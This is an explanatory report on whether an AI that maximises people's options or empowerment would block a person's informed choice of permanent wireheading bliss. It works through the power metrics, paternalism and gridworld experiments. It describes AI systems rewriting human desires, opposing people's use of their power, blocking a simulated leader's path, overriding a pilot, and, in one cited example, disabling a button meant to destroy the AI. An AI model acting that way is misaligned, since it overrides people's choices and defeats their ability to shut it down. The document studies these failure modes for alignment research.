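# Whether an option-preserving AI must forbid people from freely choosing permanent bliss

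## The question and the case it turns on

Wireheading is the production of pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, instead of through events in a person's life. The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, in which a man apparently starves to death while a current runs into the pleasure centre of his brain. James Olds and Peter Milner had discovered in 1953 that direct stimulation of certain brain regions is rewarding enough that animals will work for it, and in the 1960s scientists tried such stimulation on people. Drugs act on the same system chemically, but the body adapts and the pleasure fades. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that defends a carefully engineered form of wireheading, reports that the bliss from an electrode does not appear to weaken with use, and that mice with free access to it neglect food and sleep.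 Some people behave in the same way, but the essay says that most of the compulsion in humans comes when they are suffering, and that people who already feel well can leave the stimulation button alone for long enough to do other things.

In this report, wireheading is something that happens to people. AI researchers also use the word for a machine that seizes control of its own reward signal, which is a separate problem.

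### From imposed bliss to protected options

The fear that an AI might wirehead people against their will comes from considering what a very powerful AI might do if programmers told it to maximise human pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, start from a finding in neuroscience that pleasure is a "gloss" which small regions of the brain add to sensations. To maximise pleasure in this sense, the AI would not need to provide good meals or friendships. It could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to apply the maximum gloss to every sensation a person has. Or it could rebuild people's brains so that the gloss attaches to one experience that is easy to supply, such as lying immobile on the ground.

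Muehlhauser and Helm think that telling the AI to satisfy people's desires instead would fail in much the same way. People's preferences are incoherent and often conflict with other people's, so it may be easier for the AI to rewrite desires than to satisfy them. It could make everyone want only to lie on the ground, and then satisfy that desire. Muehlhauser and Helm openly assume that the machine has enormous power to reshape the world and that it takes its goal literally. An AI that understood what its programmers meant by "pleasure", and cared about that, would not behave like this. But nobody can be sure of building one, so it is worth looking for an objective that would be safe even if a machine took it literally.

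One candidate is an option-preserving AI, whose objective is to keep or increase the range of things people can achieve. It has no reason to put anyone into permanent bliss, since a person lying on the ground in bliss can achieve almost nothing. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain why one might prefer this objective to learning what people want. Human preferences change, an observer cannot determine them exactly, and predictions about them stay uncertain. Their proposed AI therefore estimates how many goals a person *could* attain, whatever she turns out to want, and tries to keep that number high. It forms no beliefs about which goals she actually has. Their "cautious assessment" is that such an objective might be safer than ones based directly on utility. They base this on mathematics and stylised examples, so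 it is more a reasoned hope than a finding.

Jacob Cannell makes a bolder case for the idea in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, where he argues that a safe AI need not learn a detailed model of human values because it "simply needs to empower us". Empowerment here means, roughly, how much a person's actions can influence the future. He reasons that more knowledge, health, wealth and time make almost any long-term goal easier to reach, so an AI that supplies these serves people even if it does not know their final aims. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports that researchers have proposed empowerment as a universal objective for assistive AI, one that requires no knowledge of the human's goals.

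All these proposals protect a person by setting aside what she currently wants. An AI built this way has no incentive to tamper with her wants. But setting them aside becomes a problem if she wants to stop having options.

### An early version of the puzzle

In 2010, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, raised a similar problem in a discussion of "Friendly AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Another participant had just pointed out that no rodent in the stimulation experiments seemed ever to have resisted the electrode through willpower. The commenter replied with five thought experiments. In each, a supposedly friendly AI does something involving wireheading, and the reader has to decide whether its behaviour is evidence of a programming mistake.

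In the first scenario, programmers have told the AI to respect the autonomy of the human will and to try to prevent people from hurting themselves. When someone threatens suicide, the AI offers to make that person a wirehead, but it stimulates only those who accept. In the second, the AI extends the offer to all mankind and adds an effective but somewhat unpleasant treatment for people who have tried the wire and want to quit. In the third, anyone who takes the treatment can never go back to the wire. In the fourth, the AI bars people who still use the wire from contributing genes to future generations, partly because it wants to breed people who can be happy without its help. In the fifth, this breeding programme conflicts with another, meant to make mankind more rational, and the AI checks the details of its programming and decides in favour of happiness.

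The central conflict already appears in the first experiment, where the AI is instructed to respect a person's will and to protect them from self-harm. Both instructions are sensible, and wireheading lets the AI claim to have followed them. Whether it has depends on whether life on the wire is a harm, which the instructions leave open. In the third experiment, the irreversible step leads out of bliss, so a person who takes the treatment regains ordinary life and loses the wire for good. Anyone who objects to permanent bliss solely because it closes off an option should also feel some unease about the treatment, though it closes off far less.

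None of the five cases is quite the hard one. In the first, the people are suicidal and the AI approaches them without being asked. The second is reversible. In the fourth and fifth, the AI is pursuing plans for the species, which would be alarming whatever one thinks of wireheading.

### The standard case

In a different case, a healthy adult with no dependants could attain any of eight goals in life. (The number is arbitrary and keeps the arithmetic easy.) She asks an AI for permanent bliss, an irreversible state of intense pleasure in which she can no longer pursue anything else. She knows what the procedure does and that she cannot come back. Nobody has pressured her, and the AI did not suggest it.

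Each detail removes a reason for refusal that would otherwise settle the matter too quickly. Her health matters because, as *Wireheading Done Right* reports, suffering drives people to press the button. If she were in pain or depressed, one could say that she needed treatment and was seeking the nearest relief. Because she has no dependants, no child would be neglected, though other people could still be affected. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* points to alcoholism as an existing way of stimulating reward that incapacitates people and creates lasting social problems, and a society in which many people chose permanent bliss might have worse ones. The standard case, however, concerns a single request. She is also assumed to be informed. One may doubt that anybody can be informed about a state she has never been in, but if she cannot be, the case is easier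 to decide, so it is better to ask first what would follow if she could.

Three neighbouring cases are easy to confuse with hers.

In the first case, the bliss is imposed. This is Muehlhauser and Helm's scenario, and the option-preserving objective was designed with this kind of interference in mind. Imposing bliss takes away a person's options without her consent, so people who care about options and people who care about consent will both condemn it. The case is therefore of little use in deciding which of the two they ought to care about when they conflict.

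If the bliss were reversible, so that she could spend a month on the wire and then return to her life, she would lose only that month and could still pursue most of her eight goals. But "reversible" can mean either that she could stop or that she will stop. A switch within reach makes the bliss reversible in the first sense, but the mice had something like it, and hunger did not lead them to use it. If she could leave but will never want to while the bliss lasts, it may be permanent in practice. The second LessWrong experiment partly addresses this by offering treatment to those who wish to quit, which helps only if they can still form that wish. A timer that ends the stimulation whatever she wants at that point would make the bliss reversible in the second, stronger sense.

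The last neighbouring case is a raised mood that leaves a person active. *Wireheading Done Right* defines wireheads broadly, as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time, so a wirehead could still hold down a job. The essay describes a hypothetical, sustainable "fast euphoria" that makes people much more motivated to explore, work and meet others. *Wirehead Hedonism* similarly argues that drugs acting on dopamine heighten novelty-seeking, and that "feeling blissful isn't the same as being 'blissed-out'". If they are right, such a change might leave a woman able to achieve more goals than before, and an option-preserving AI would have grounds to recommend it. These are forecasts by advocates, though, and *Wireheading Done Right* also warns that people on existing stimulants can spend tens of hours repeating one pleasant task while their other interests fall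 away. A raised mood can therefore move by degrees towards the standard case, in which the woman has chosen the far extreme.

Her request also differs from entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine because she asks only for the pleasure, not the illusion the machine would give of writing a great novel or making a friend.

### What the AI might do

"Would the AI let her?" is too coarse a question, because there are at least five ways for it to respond.

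| Response | What the AI does | Can she still have permanent bliss? |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Supplies it on request | Yes, at once |
| Ask for confirmation | Checks, perhaps more than once, that she means it | Yes, if she repeats the request |
| Delay | Makes her wait | Yes, later |
| Decline to supply | Takes no part, and leaves other suppliers alone | Only if someone else provides it |
| Actively block | Stops her, and stops anyone who would help her | No |

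Most of these appear in the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, expect from a machine that promotes human power. Their AI sometimes asks for confirmation, since a command may be a slip. It has a reason to delay irreversible acts, because the human keeps the power to decide until the act happens. But it should "eventually obey", because otherwise the human could never attain the goal behind the command. They hypothesise, without a formal analysis, that the AI would give a person the means of self-harm only if it believed she would most probably not use them to harm herself. In their one worked example of blocking, a simple model with a button that destroys the AI, the AI usually disables the button. That example concerns the AI's own survival and does not show that the AI would stop a woman from doing something to herself.

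To *forbid* permanent bliss here means to block it, and declining to supply it sometimes amounts to the same thing. If a clinic across town performs the procedure, an AI that declines has only refused to take part, like a doctor who won't perform an operation she thinks unwise but that her colleagues still offer. If the AI runs every clinic, or if only the AI can perform the procedure safely, its refusal prevents the person from having it. A month's wait is only a delay, but a wait that the AI renews each month until the person dies is a refusal. Requiring confirmation can also become a refusal if no number of confirmations is ever enough.

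These distinctions are easy to overlook in argument. In the comments under Cannell's essay, JenniferRM asked how an empowering AI would react if, after centuries of good life, she tried to reduce her own empowerment to zero. The reply, apparently from Cannell, was that an AI optimising solely for her empowerment "would not want you to ever give up". That may well be true, but it leaves open whether the AI would try to dissuade her, make her wait or stop her.

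### Capabilities and paternalism

Two older bodies of thought bear on which response would be justified. One is the capability approach to welfare, which Heitzig and Potham trace to the economist Amartya Sen and name as an inspiration for their measure of power. It distinguishes functionings from capabilities. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as cycling to work. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. Someone with a working bicycle, the skill to ride it and a usable road has the capability to cycle to work even if she takes the bus every day of her life. She would lose that capability if she made herself permanently unable to ride. The woman in the standard case proposes to make herself permanently unable to do nearly everything, in exchange for a single functioning, being in bliss.

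The other is the philosophy of paternalism, the practice of interfering with a person for her own good. *Soft* paternalism permits this only where the person's choice is uninformed or involuntary. A forum post, *brief thoughts on justifications for paternalism*, gives the example of John, who is about to do something because he thinks it will bring him $1,000, when it will actually cost him $1,000. A friend who stops him is a soft paternalist. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) observes that people have long accepted a chooser's ignorance as a justification for interfering, and that governments often make freedom of choice depend on what the chooser knows. *Hard* paternalism permits interference even where the choice is informed and voluntary. If John knows, for example, that he will lose the money at a card table and wants to play anyway, a friend who drags him away for his own good is a hard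 paternalist.

Confirmation and a short delay fit within soft paternalism, since they help establish whether the woman understands and means what she asks. The standard case supposes that she does, so blocking her for her own good would be hard paternalism. The same forum post lists another ground for interference, that a choice may not reflect a person's "true" preferences, as with an addict. Someone could describe any interference as soft by claiming that nobody truly wants permanent bliss, but they would need evidence about this woman beyond the fact that she asked.

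It is also unclear whether an option-preserving AI would be a paternalist. The AI that Heitzig and Potham describe would not judge what is good for her. If it blocked her, it would do so because her attainable goals were about to fall to almost none. But in their 2025 paper, they call the ability to pursue diverse goals essential for wellbeing, and they would build the AI partly for that reason. If the AI blocked her, the charge of hard paternalism would therefore apply to the people who chose its objective.

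## How an AI measures a person's options, and why chosen bliss counts as a loss

An AI can protect a person's options only if its designers have given it a way to measure them. Empowerment, the older metric, measures a person's influence over the future. Heitzig and Potham developed an alternative, the human power metric, which counts the goals a person can attain. Both metrics give the same values for the woman in the standard case, and both fall to zero bits if she receives the bliss she asks for.

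### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the idea in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). They wanted a quantity that a living thing could try to increase from moment to moment to help it survive, even if it knew little about the wider world. They did not have AI assistants in mind. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* quotes their examples: a bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and so can reach more places, a chimpanzee of high status has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money has more options.

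To put a number on this, imagine that the woman has a panel of eight buttons. Each one takes her to a different one of her eight goals and never fails. Someone watching her, who thinks she is equally likely to press any of them, is uncertain about how things will turn out. That uncertainty is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one possibility from eight. Once the observer sees which button she presses, no uncertainty remains. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

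MI(actions; states) = H(states) − H(states | actions)

H(states) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(states | actions) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows the action. Here the difference is 3 − 0 = 3 bits.

This figure depends on how she chooses. If she presses the same button every day, the outcome is never in doubt, and the mutual information is 0, although the other seven buttons still work. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore take the *largest* value that any way of choosing could produce. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, since the same calculation gives the most information that a telephone line can carry. In this case her actions are the message and the future state of the world is what arrives at the other end. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, write the definition for a sequence of *n* actions as follows,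 in slightly different notation:

Empowerment = max over p(aⁿ | s_t) of MI(aⁿ; s_{t+n} | s_t)

Here s_t is the current state, aⁿ is the next *n* actions, and s_{t+n} is the state *n* steps later. The term p(aⁿ | s_t) is a way of choosing among the actions.

Taking the maximum makes empowerment a measure of what she could do, so an option she never uses counts in full. But her choice among the options has to affect the outcome. If all eight buttons did the same thing, her empowerment would be 0. It would also be 0 if they all set off the same roulette wheel, because knowing which button she pressed wouldn't help the observer predict where the ball would land.

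Klyubin and his colleagues had in mind a creature that increases its own empowerment. In *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani applied the measure to the person a robot serves, so that the robot acts to keep the *human's* channel capacity high. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, the most famous of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. To follow that law, a robot has to know what harm is. The capacity rule covers many harms without defining harm. If a robot breaks a woman's leg or locks her in a room, her actions can bring about fewer states than before, and the robot registers a loss. Permanent bliss registers as a loss for the same reason. The formula has no term for pain or pleasure, so it treats the bliss and the broken leg as the same kind of loss.

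Channel capacity also has the strange consequence of counting futures that a person doesn't know how to reach. Cannell's essay points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody could work out which keys to press, but the maximum is taken over every possible sequence, so the money counts as within reach. A commenter under the essay imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Her empowerment would be enormous because each action would lead to a different future, but she would have no idea which action led to a future she would like.

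### From outcomes to goals

Heitzig and Potham make a related complaint. Channel capacity, they argue, has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they take to be a key part of what power is. In their metric, a goal is a set of states of the world, namely all those in which the person has what she wants. "Owning a boat" is the set of states in which she owns a boat. The AI needs a model of how the world changes and another of how she would behave if she had a particular goal. It then takes the possible goals one at a time and works out her goal-attainment capability for each, which they write as C:

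- C = 1 if she has already attained the goal.
- C = 0 if everything has come to an end and she has not attained it.
- Otherwise, C = γ_h × (the expected value of C at the next step).

The factor γ_h is slightly below 1, so C is the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. If γ_h is 0.99 and she is certain to succeed in ten steps, C is about 0.90. The model of her behaviour can allow for mistakes and ignorance, so the keystrokes that would make her a billionaire add almost nothing to C, because she is unlikely to type them.

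Her individual power, I, combines these numbers over all possible goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + C₃^ζ + …)

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. One is that power over unrelated parts of life should add up, which leads to the logarithm. If she can choose freely among eight careers (3 bits) and, independently, among four places to live (2 bits), she has 32 combinations, or 5 bits. They require the exponent ζ to be greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more than unreliable ones, and they suggest 2 as a natural value. With ζ = 2, if she has an even chance of attaining each of eight goals, each goal contributes a quarter. The total is 2, which gives her 1 bit of power, as much as someone with two goals she can be sure of attaining.

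The metric borrows from Sen the idea that an unused capability counts in full. But some versions of the capability approach need a list of the capabilities that matter most, and Heitzig and Potham note that such a list is hard to compile. They avoid the problem by counting any condition that a human might happen to want. One of their requirements, which they call neutrality, is that power may depend only on how attainable the various goals are, and never on which goals they are. Raising a child and collecting bus tickets have equal weight. (What Sen himself would say about giving up capabilities is a separate matter.)

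Neutrality also lets the AI work without knowing the woman's actual goals. Heitzig and Potham give reasons for distrusting predictions of what people want, and they also want to test a working hypothesis that an AI with no beliefs about anyone's current goals could still be useful as well as safe. In the standard case, the woman has announced her goal, but the metric gives that announcement no special weight and still treats permanent bliss as one of many possible goals.

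### The standard case in bits

If she can attain *k* different goals for certain, and the discount for delay is small enough to ignore, the formula reduces to log₂ *k*. Channel capacity gives the same answer, since each goal is an outcome she can select.

| Her situation | Goals she can be sure of | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life, no bliss available | 8 | 3 bits |
| Bliss available, not yet chosen | 9 | 3.17 bits |
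| In permanent bliss | 1 | 0 bits |

The offer adds 0.17 bits to her measured options, and accepting it removes 3.17. The intensity of the bliss affects neither figure, because its C cannot exceed 1, the value for any goal she is sure to attain. Heitzig and Potham regard this ceiling as an advantage because it prevents "utility monsters", imaginary beings whose unlimited capacity for satisfaction would outweigh everybody else's. The ceiling also means that no amount of happiness can compensate for losing the other eight goals.

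The size of the loss depends on her prospects. A woman with the same eight goals but only an even chance of attaining each would start from 1 bit, so she would have less to lose. Someone with a single goal she was sure to attain would lose nothing on this measure by entering bliss. This result is uncomfortable, because the people with the fewest alternatives are also those whose request for bliss one might most want to look into.

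The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that being in bliss attains exactly one goal. Suppose the designers had listed "feeling no pain", "being calm", "being happy" and "being in bliss" as separate goals. A woman in permanent bliss would attain all four, each with a C of 1, so she would have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power although she could no longer choose anything. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham avoid this by making each possible course of events fulfil exactly one goal. The 2026 version requires only that every state belongs to at least one goal, and according to its appendix, the choice of goals can distort the metric when some goals come in many more variations than others. The table follows the stricter 2025 rule.

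### Other people, later times and uncertainty

An AI that serves many people needs a single number for all of them. The present power of a group, P, is:

P = −log₂ (the sum over all people of 2^(−ξI))

One can think of 2^(−ξI) as a penalty for a person's lack of power. With ξ set to 1, somebody with 3 bits adds 1/8 to the sum, and somebody with 0 bits adds 1. Suppose the woman and seven others all have 3 bits, so that the penalties add up to 1. When she enters bliss, her own penalty becomes 1. Even if the AI could then give the other seven almost unlimited power, the total would stay above 1 and the group would count as worse off than before. Heitzig and Potham intend this, because they want to protect a person's last bit of choice from being traded away for the benefit of others. They grant that so much aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but they think the idea of minimal individual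 rights can justify it. Such rights usually protect a person against other people, but in this sum her loss of power counts just as heavily when she requests it herself.

Time enters in a similar way. Long-term power, L, adds up the penalties at the present moment and all later ones:

L = −log₂ (the expected value of [the sum over times of γ_r^(delay) × 2^(−ηP)]^ρ)

The factor γ_r sets how much the future counts, η how strongly the AI avoids periods of very low power, and ρ how strongly it avoids uncertainty. To see how the standard case comes out, let γ_r be 0.99, set the other three parameters (ξ, η and ρ) to 1, and suppose that she is the only person and that her life or her bliss continues indefinitely. (These values are for illustration. The long-term scores are negative because the formula adds up shortfalls, so only the comparisons between them matter.)

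| What happens | Total penalty | Long-term power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody offers her bliss | 12.5 | −3.64 bits |
| The offer stands and she never accepts | 11.1 | −3.47 bits |
| She accepts at once | 99.1 | −6.63 bits |

Whether bliss counts as a gain or a loss therefore depends on which times the AI considers. With γ_r at 0, it would consider only the present, when bliss is a ninth option and the offer is an improvement. When it also considers later times, the offer is an improvement only if she doesn't choose bliss.

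Even a very small chance that she accepts cancels the benefit of making the offer. If she can accept the offer only now, making it lowers the penalty at a single moment from 1/8 to 1/9, or by about 0.014, whereas accepting it adds about 87 to the total penalty. With these numbers, making the offer lowers her expected long-term power unless the chance that she accepts is below about one in 6,200. In the 2025 version of the metric, the AI predicts what people will do by averaging over their possible goals. If it gave her nine goals equal weight, it would estimate that chance at about one in nine.

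Permanent bliss counts as a large loss only if designers model it as a state that repeats at every step. The formula stops adding penalties when the model reaches an end state, so if designers treated entering bliss as an end state, accepting it would score about −0.14 bits, far better than a long ordinary life. The general formula doesn't prevent this mistake, but Heitzig and Potham avoid it in their own example of a button that destroys the AI. They model the destroyed state as one that repeats, so its penalties keep accumulating.

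### How little consent changes the score

The metric scores a state by what a person can attain in it. Heitzig and Potham require each C to depend only on the probabilities of what will happen, and the score of a whole course of events to depend only on people's power at each moment, a principle they call "momentism". Under both requirements, it makes no difference who brought a state about or whether the person in it agreed.

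In the standard case, freely chosen bliss scores almost the same as forced bliss. If somebody forces the woman into bliss, and she could have done nothing about it even at the start, the total penalty is 100 and her long-term power is −6.64 bits. If she chooses bliss freely, her long-term power is −6.63 bits. The difference of about a hundredth of a bit comes entirely from the first moment, when she has nine options if she is free to choose and none if she is forced.

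Having the AI treat "in bliss by her own choice" and "in bliss by force" as different states would not help much. The distinction could add an option to her list before she decides. Afterwards, her score would be log₂ 1 = 0 in either state, because each counts as one goal attained, at least if both states offer her the same opportunities.

Ignoring consent is a reasonable safeguard against an AI that might manipulate people into agreeing. If consent cancelled the penalty, such an AI would have a reason to obtain it by whatever means worked. But ignoring consent also means treating the woman's considered request almost the same as an assault.

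### Do more options serve almost any aim?

All this would matter less if people's aims rarely conflicted with having more options. Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that power helps with almost any long-term goal, which would make such conflicts rare. He calls this instrumental convergence and states it as a limit. He thinks that, for a wide class of values, the less a person discounts the future, the more closely the plan that maximises her power resembles the plan that maximises what she values.

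The argument works best for aims that more options can always help achieve. An astronomer who wants to understand the universe can always use another year or a better telescope. The woman in the standard case needs options until the procedure is over, because she has to stay alive and get access to it. After that, no further option brings her closer to her aim. Cannell concedes in the comments that the convergence clearly fails for people who want to die, and it seems to fail for permanent bliss for the same reason.

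In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner raised a broader objection that also applies to people with ordinary aims. An AI that aims only to make him powerful would do so regardless of what he might use the power for. It even has a reason to oppose his using it at all, since that could leave him with less. Steiner compares people's changing values to rivers running downhill to the ocean, and the trouble with ending up there is forgetting where one started. He fears that under an empowering AI, a kind person and a sadist would both end up wanting only power.

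In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes separates people's final aims, such as friendship, beauty and fun, from the power they seek as a means to them. An AI that maximises people's future power will help them gain power, but its objective is better served if they do not "cash in" that power for their final aims, or even want to. Byrnes notes that this sounds contradictory, since the AI would be restricting people for the sake of their power. He explains that the AI aims for people to be powerful *later*, and the power they have now includes the power to give that up. This also separates the second and third rows of the long-term table above.

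The objection also undermines the idea that an option-preserving AI has no incentive to tamper with a person's wants. If later options count, the woman's desire for permanent bliss threatens the score, and the AI could remove that threat by changing her mind. Byrnes gives a similar example in the comments on Cannell's essay. An AI could spend Monday collecting resources for someone or brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, and he could not see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI would find it more efficient to create the wealth itself. That may be true of wealth, but it doesn't help when a person's score is low because she has chosen to give up her later options.

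Cannell also imagines two stages, in which the AI first makes people powerful and they then spend their power as they like. Byrnes answers that the AI would foresee the second stage and act in the first to prevent it. Cannell then suggests an AI that maximises people's empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048, and ignores how they spend it in 2049. Byrnes accepts that this AI would not have the problem he described. But it would treat the woman's request very differently depending on whether she made it before or after that date.

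Cannell's most important concession is that empowerment alone doesn't account for short-term pleasures. If someone were considering a $100 meal, an AI that maximized only her empowerment would always favor keeping the money. He therefore recommends using empowerment only for the long-term part of what people value, and combining it with a learned model of what they want in the short term, which he expects to be much easier to build. This is why his essay's title includes the word "almost". He also thinks that much apparent spending is really exchange. Someone who pays for a submarine trip loses money but gains knowledge and a story to tell her friends.

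Neither point helps the woman in the standard case much. Her bliss is a pleasure, but it lasts for the rest of her life, so it falls within the long-term part that Cannell leaves to empowerment. It also cannot be an exchange, because it gives her nothing she could use for any other purpose.

### Empowerment in a coding assistant

Researchers have begun to train language models to empower their users, though so far on tasks much narrower than living a whole life. Ellis and colleagues did this with assistants that suggest computer code. They reason that routine code is predictable, so while a programmer types it, her actions carry little information about the finished program and her empowerment is low. An assistant can raise it by writing the routine part and stopping where she has a real decision to make.

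To find those places, Ellis and colleagues took programs people had already written and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely the text after the cut was. The assistant learned to produce the longest stretch whose combined likelihood stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the next four pieces have likelihoods of 90%, 80%, 70% and 30%. Multiplying the first three gives about 50%, and including the fourth lowers it to 15%, so the assistant stops after three. The training required no feedback from users and no guess about what they were trying to build.

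In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. In separate tests with a language model playing the programmer, the method more than doubled the best alternative's share of problems solved at the first attempt. The lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, suggests that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves the interesting work to them.

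Eighteen people is a small sample, but the result indicates that an assistant can be useful without forming a view of its user's goals, which is part of what Heitzig and Potham hope for. The result has little bearing on irreversible choices. The "state" in this system is the text of one program, and the training method identifies predictable text instead of calculating channel capacity, which is hard to compute over long periods. The programmer can also reject any suggestion, and she can declare the program finished whenever she likes, which ends every possibility of continuing it. The assistant can only suggest more text, so the experiment could not have shown whether an AI with more power over her would have let her stop.

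## What an option-maximising AI does when a person wants fewer options

Researchers have built AIs with that kind of power over another program, though only in very small simulated worlds. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper program to assist a second program, the leader, without giving the helper the leader's goal. They rewarded the helper for keeping many future positions within the leader's reach. This usually served the leader well, but under some settings the helper blocked the entrance to a hallway and kept the leader from reaching its only goal.

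### The door and the hallway

The worlds are grids of squares, and each program can move one square at a time or stay where it is. Two programs cannot occupy the same square. A green apple sits somewhere on the grid, and only the leader can collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader until it headed for the apple, then fixed its behaviour and trained the helper.

They tried three estimates of how much choice the leader has:

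- *Discrete choice* is the number of squares the leader might occupy after *n* steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the uncertainty about which square it will occupy after *n* steps, so squares it seldom visits add little.
- *Immediate choice* is the uncertainty about its very next move.

All three measures are lowest in a dead end and higher in open areas. But entropic and immediate choice depend on what the leader tends to do, whereas channel capacity takes the best case over everything the leader could do. A determined person is predictable, so if the woman in the standard case had firmly made up her mind, an AI that used immediate choice would treat her resolve as a lack of options and would have a reason to keep her undecided.

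Franzmeyer and colleagues varied two settings. The look-ahead *n* (1, 3 or 12 steps) sets how many steps from each position the helper looks when counting the leader's options. The discount factor (0.1 or 0.7) sets how much weight the helper gives to the leader's later options relative to present ones.

In the first world, a door separates the leader from the apple and stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. With a longer look-ahead and a higher discount factor, the helper goes to the switch and the leader gets the apple. With a short look-ahead and a low discount factor, the helper does nothing useful. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the short look-ahead keeps the helper from detecting that an open door would give the leader more choice.

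In the second world the door is always open, and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end hallway. The leader needs no help, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. When the discount factor is high, a helper with a longer look-ahead settles in a distant square. One with a short look-ahead stays in the entrance to the hallway and blocks it, because a leader inside would have few squares within reach. All ten runs of each set-up ended the same way.

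Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested an earlier helper, which Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, had designed to increase a person's empowerment. In the original tests, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the helper could move them. A helper that tried to guess the person's goal from a short list lacking the true one succeeded 55% of the time, since it sometimes pushed a block onto the very square the person wanted. The empowerment helper always succeeded, though it took longer than a helper that had the right goal on its list. In the door and hallway worlds it did much worse:

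| Look-ahead | Opens the door? | Leaves the hallway clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | No | Yes |
| 2 steps | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 steps | Yes | No |
| 6 to 12 steps | No | No |

Only one of the twelve look-ahead lengths worked in both worlds. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the failures came from the shortcut Du and colleagues used to estimate empowerment, which mixes the helper's own options with the leader's. A third helper, rewarded whenever the leader got the apple, succeeded in both worlds, so the task itself was not too hard.

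The hallway was an exception. In other tests of choice-maximising helpers, having more options and getting what one wants largely went together. In a game about sharing resources, two consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34% of the time when a helper handed out supplies at random. They failed about 8% of the time when the helper's reward depended directly on their wants, and 7% to 8% when it depended only on their choice. In a game of tag, helpers that maximised the leader's choice protected it better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Heitzig and Potham reported in 2025 that, in all five training runs, their simulated robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and stepped aside for a person without being given that person's goal.

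### A hallway with no way back

Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend a long look-ahead and a high discount factor to fix the blocked-hallway problem. This works because a leader who walks into the hallway can walk out again. With a look-ahead of 12 steps, which is effectively unlimited on such a small grid, entering the hallway hardly reduces the number of squares the leader can reach, whereas blocking the entrance does reduce it.

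The result changes if the leader can never leave the last square. Suppose a grid has twenty squares, one of them a trap of this kind, and the helper maximises discrete choice with a long look-ahead. The leader can reach twenty squares while the trap is open and nineteen if the helper blocks it. Once in the trap, the leader can reach only one, however far ahead the helper looks. The helper therefore compares nineteen squares for ever with twenty until the leader enters the trap and one from then on. The more weight it gives to the future, the earlier it intervenes. With a discount factor of 0.7, it blocks the trap as soon as a leader heading there is within eight steps. With 0.1, it does so only when the leader is one step away.

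The AI would be working as designed. Franzmeyer and colleagues intend their objective to avoid, among other things, states that one cannot leave. They justify this with a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and others, which shows that for most possible aims, a rational agent does better by moving to where it can reach more states. The result does not guarantee this for any particular aim. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept this limit and present extra choice as the best bet when the helper has no further information about what the other party wants. In the standard case, the AI has further information because the woman has told it what she wants.

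A later theorem also doesn't cover final states. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that, with a long enough horizon, maximising a form of empowerment guarantees a person a certain average level of success across the goals she might have. The proof assumes that her behaviour covers all possible states evenly and that, given unlimited time, she could reach any of them. Permanent bliss violates the second assumption, because a person in it can't reach any other state. Even where the guarantee holds, the average could be high while one goal remained out of reach.

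The closest experiment with a final state used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Du and colleagues gave human players an automatic copilot whose reward included a term for the player's empowerment. With a suitable weight on that term, the copilot steadied the craft and players landed more often. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a craft in the air can still go to many places but can't go anywhere once it lands.

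Cannell dismisses this as a badly chosen setting in a game that is too short to be informative. If fuel were limited and a crash meant death, he argues, landing would keep the most options open, because the pilot could live on for years afterwards. That seems right about landing, but it depends on the pilot having something to do once the craft is down, and permanent bliss leaves a person nothing further to do.

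### Confirming a command

Some requests for fewer options do not conflict with the AI's objective. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider how long a menu their AI would offer to somebody who sometimes picks the wrong item. If she is about twenty times as likely to pick the item she wants as any particular other one, and the exponent ζ in the power metric is 2, the AI would offer about 19 items. On a longer menu, her growing error rate would reduce the effective number of goals she can attain by more than the extra items would increase it, so the AI would shorten the menu without being asked.

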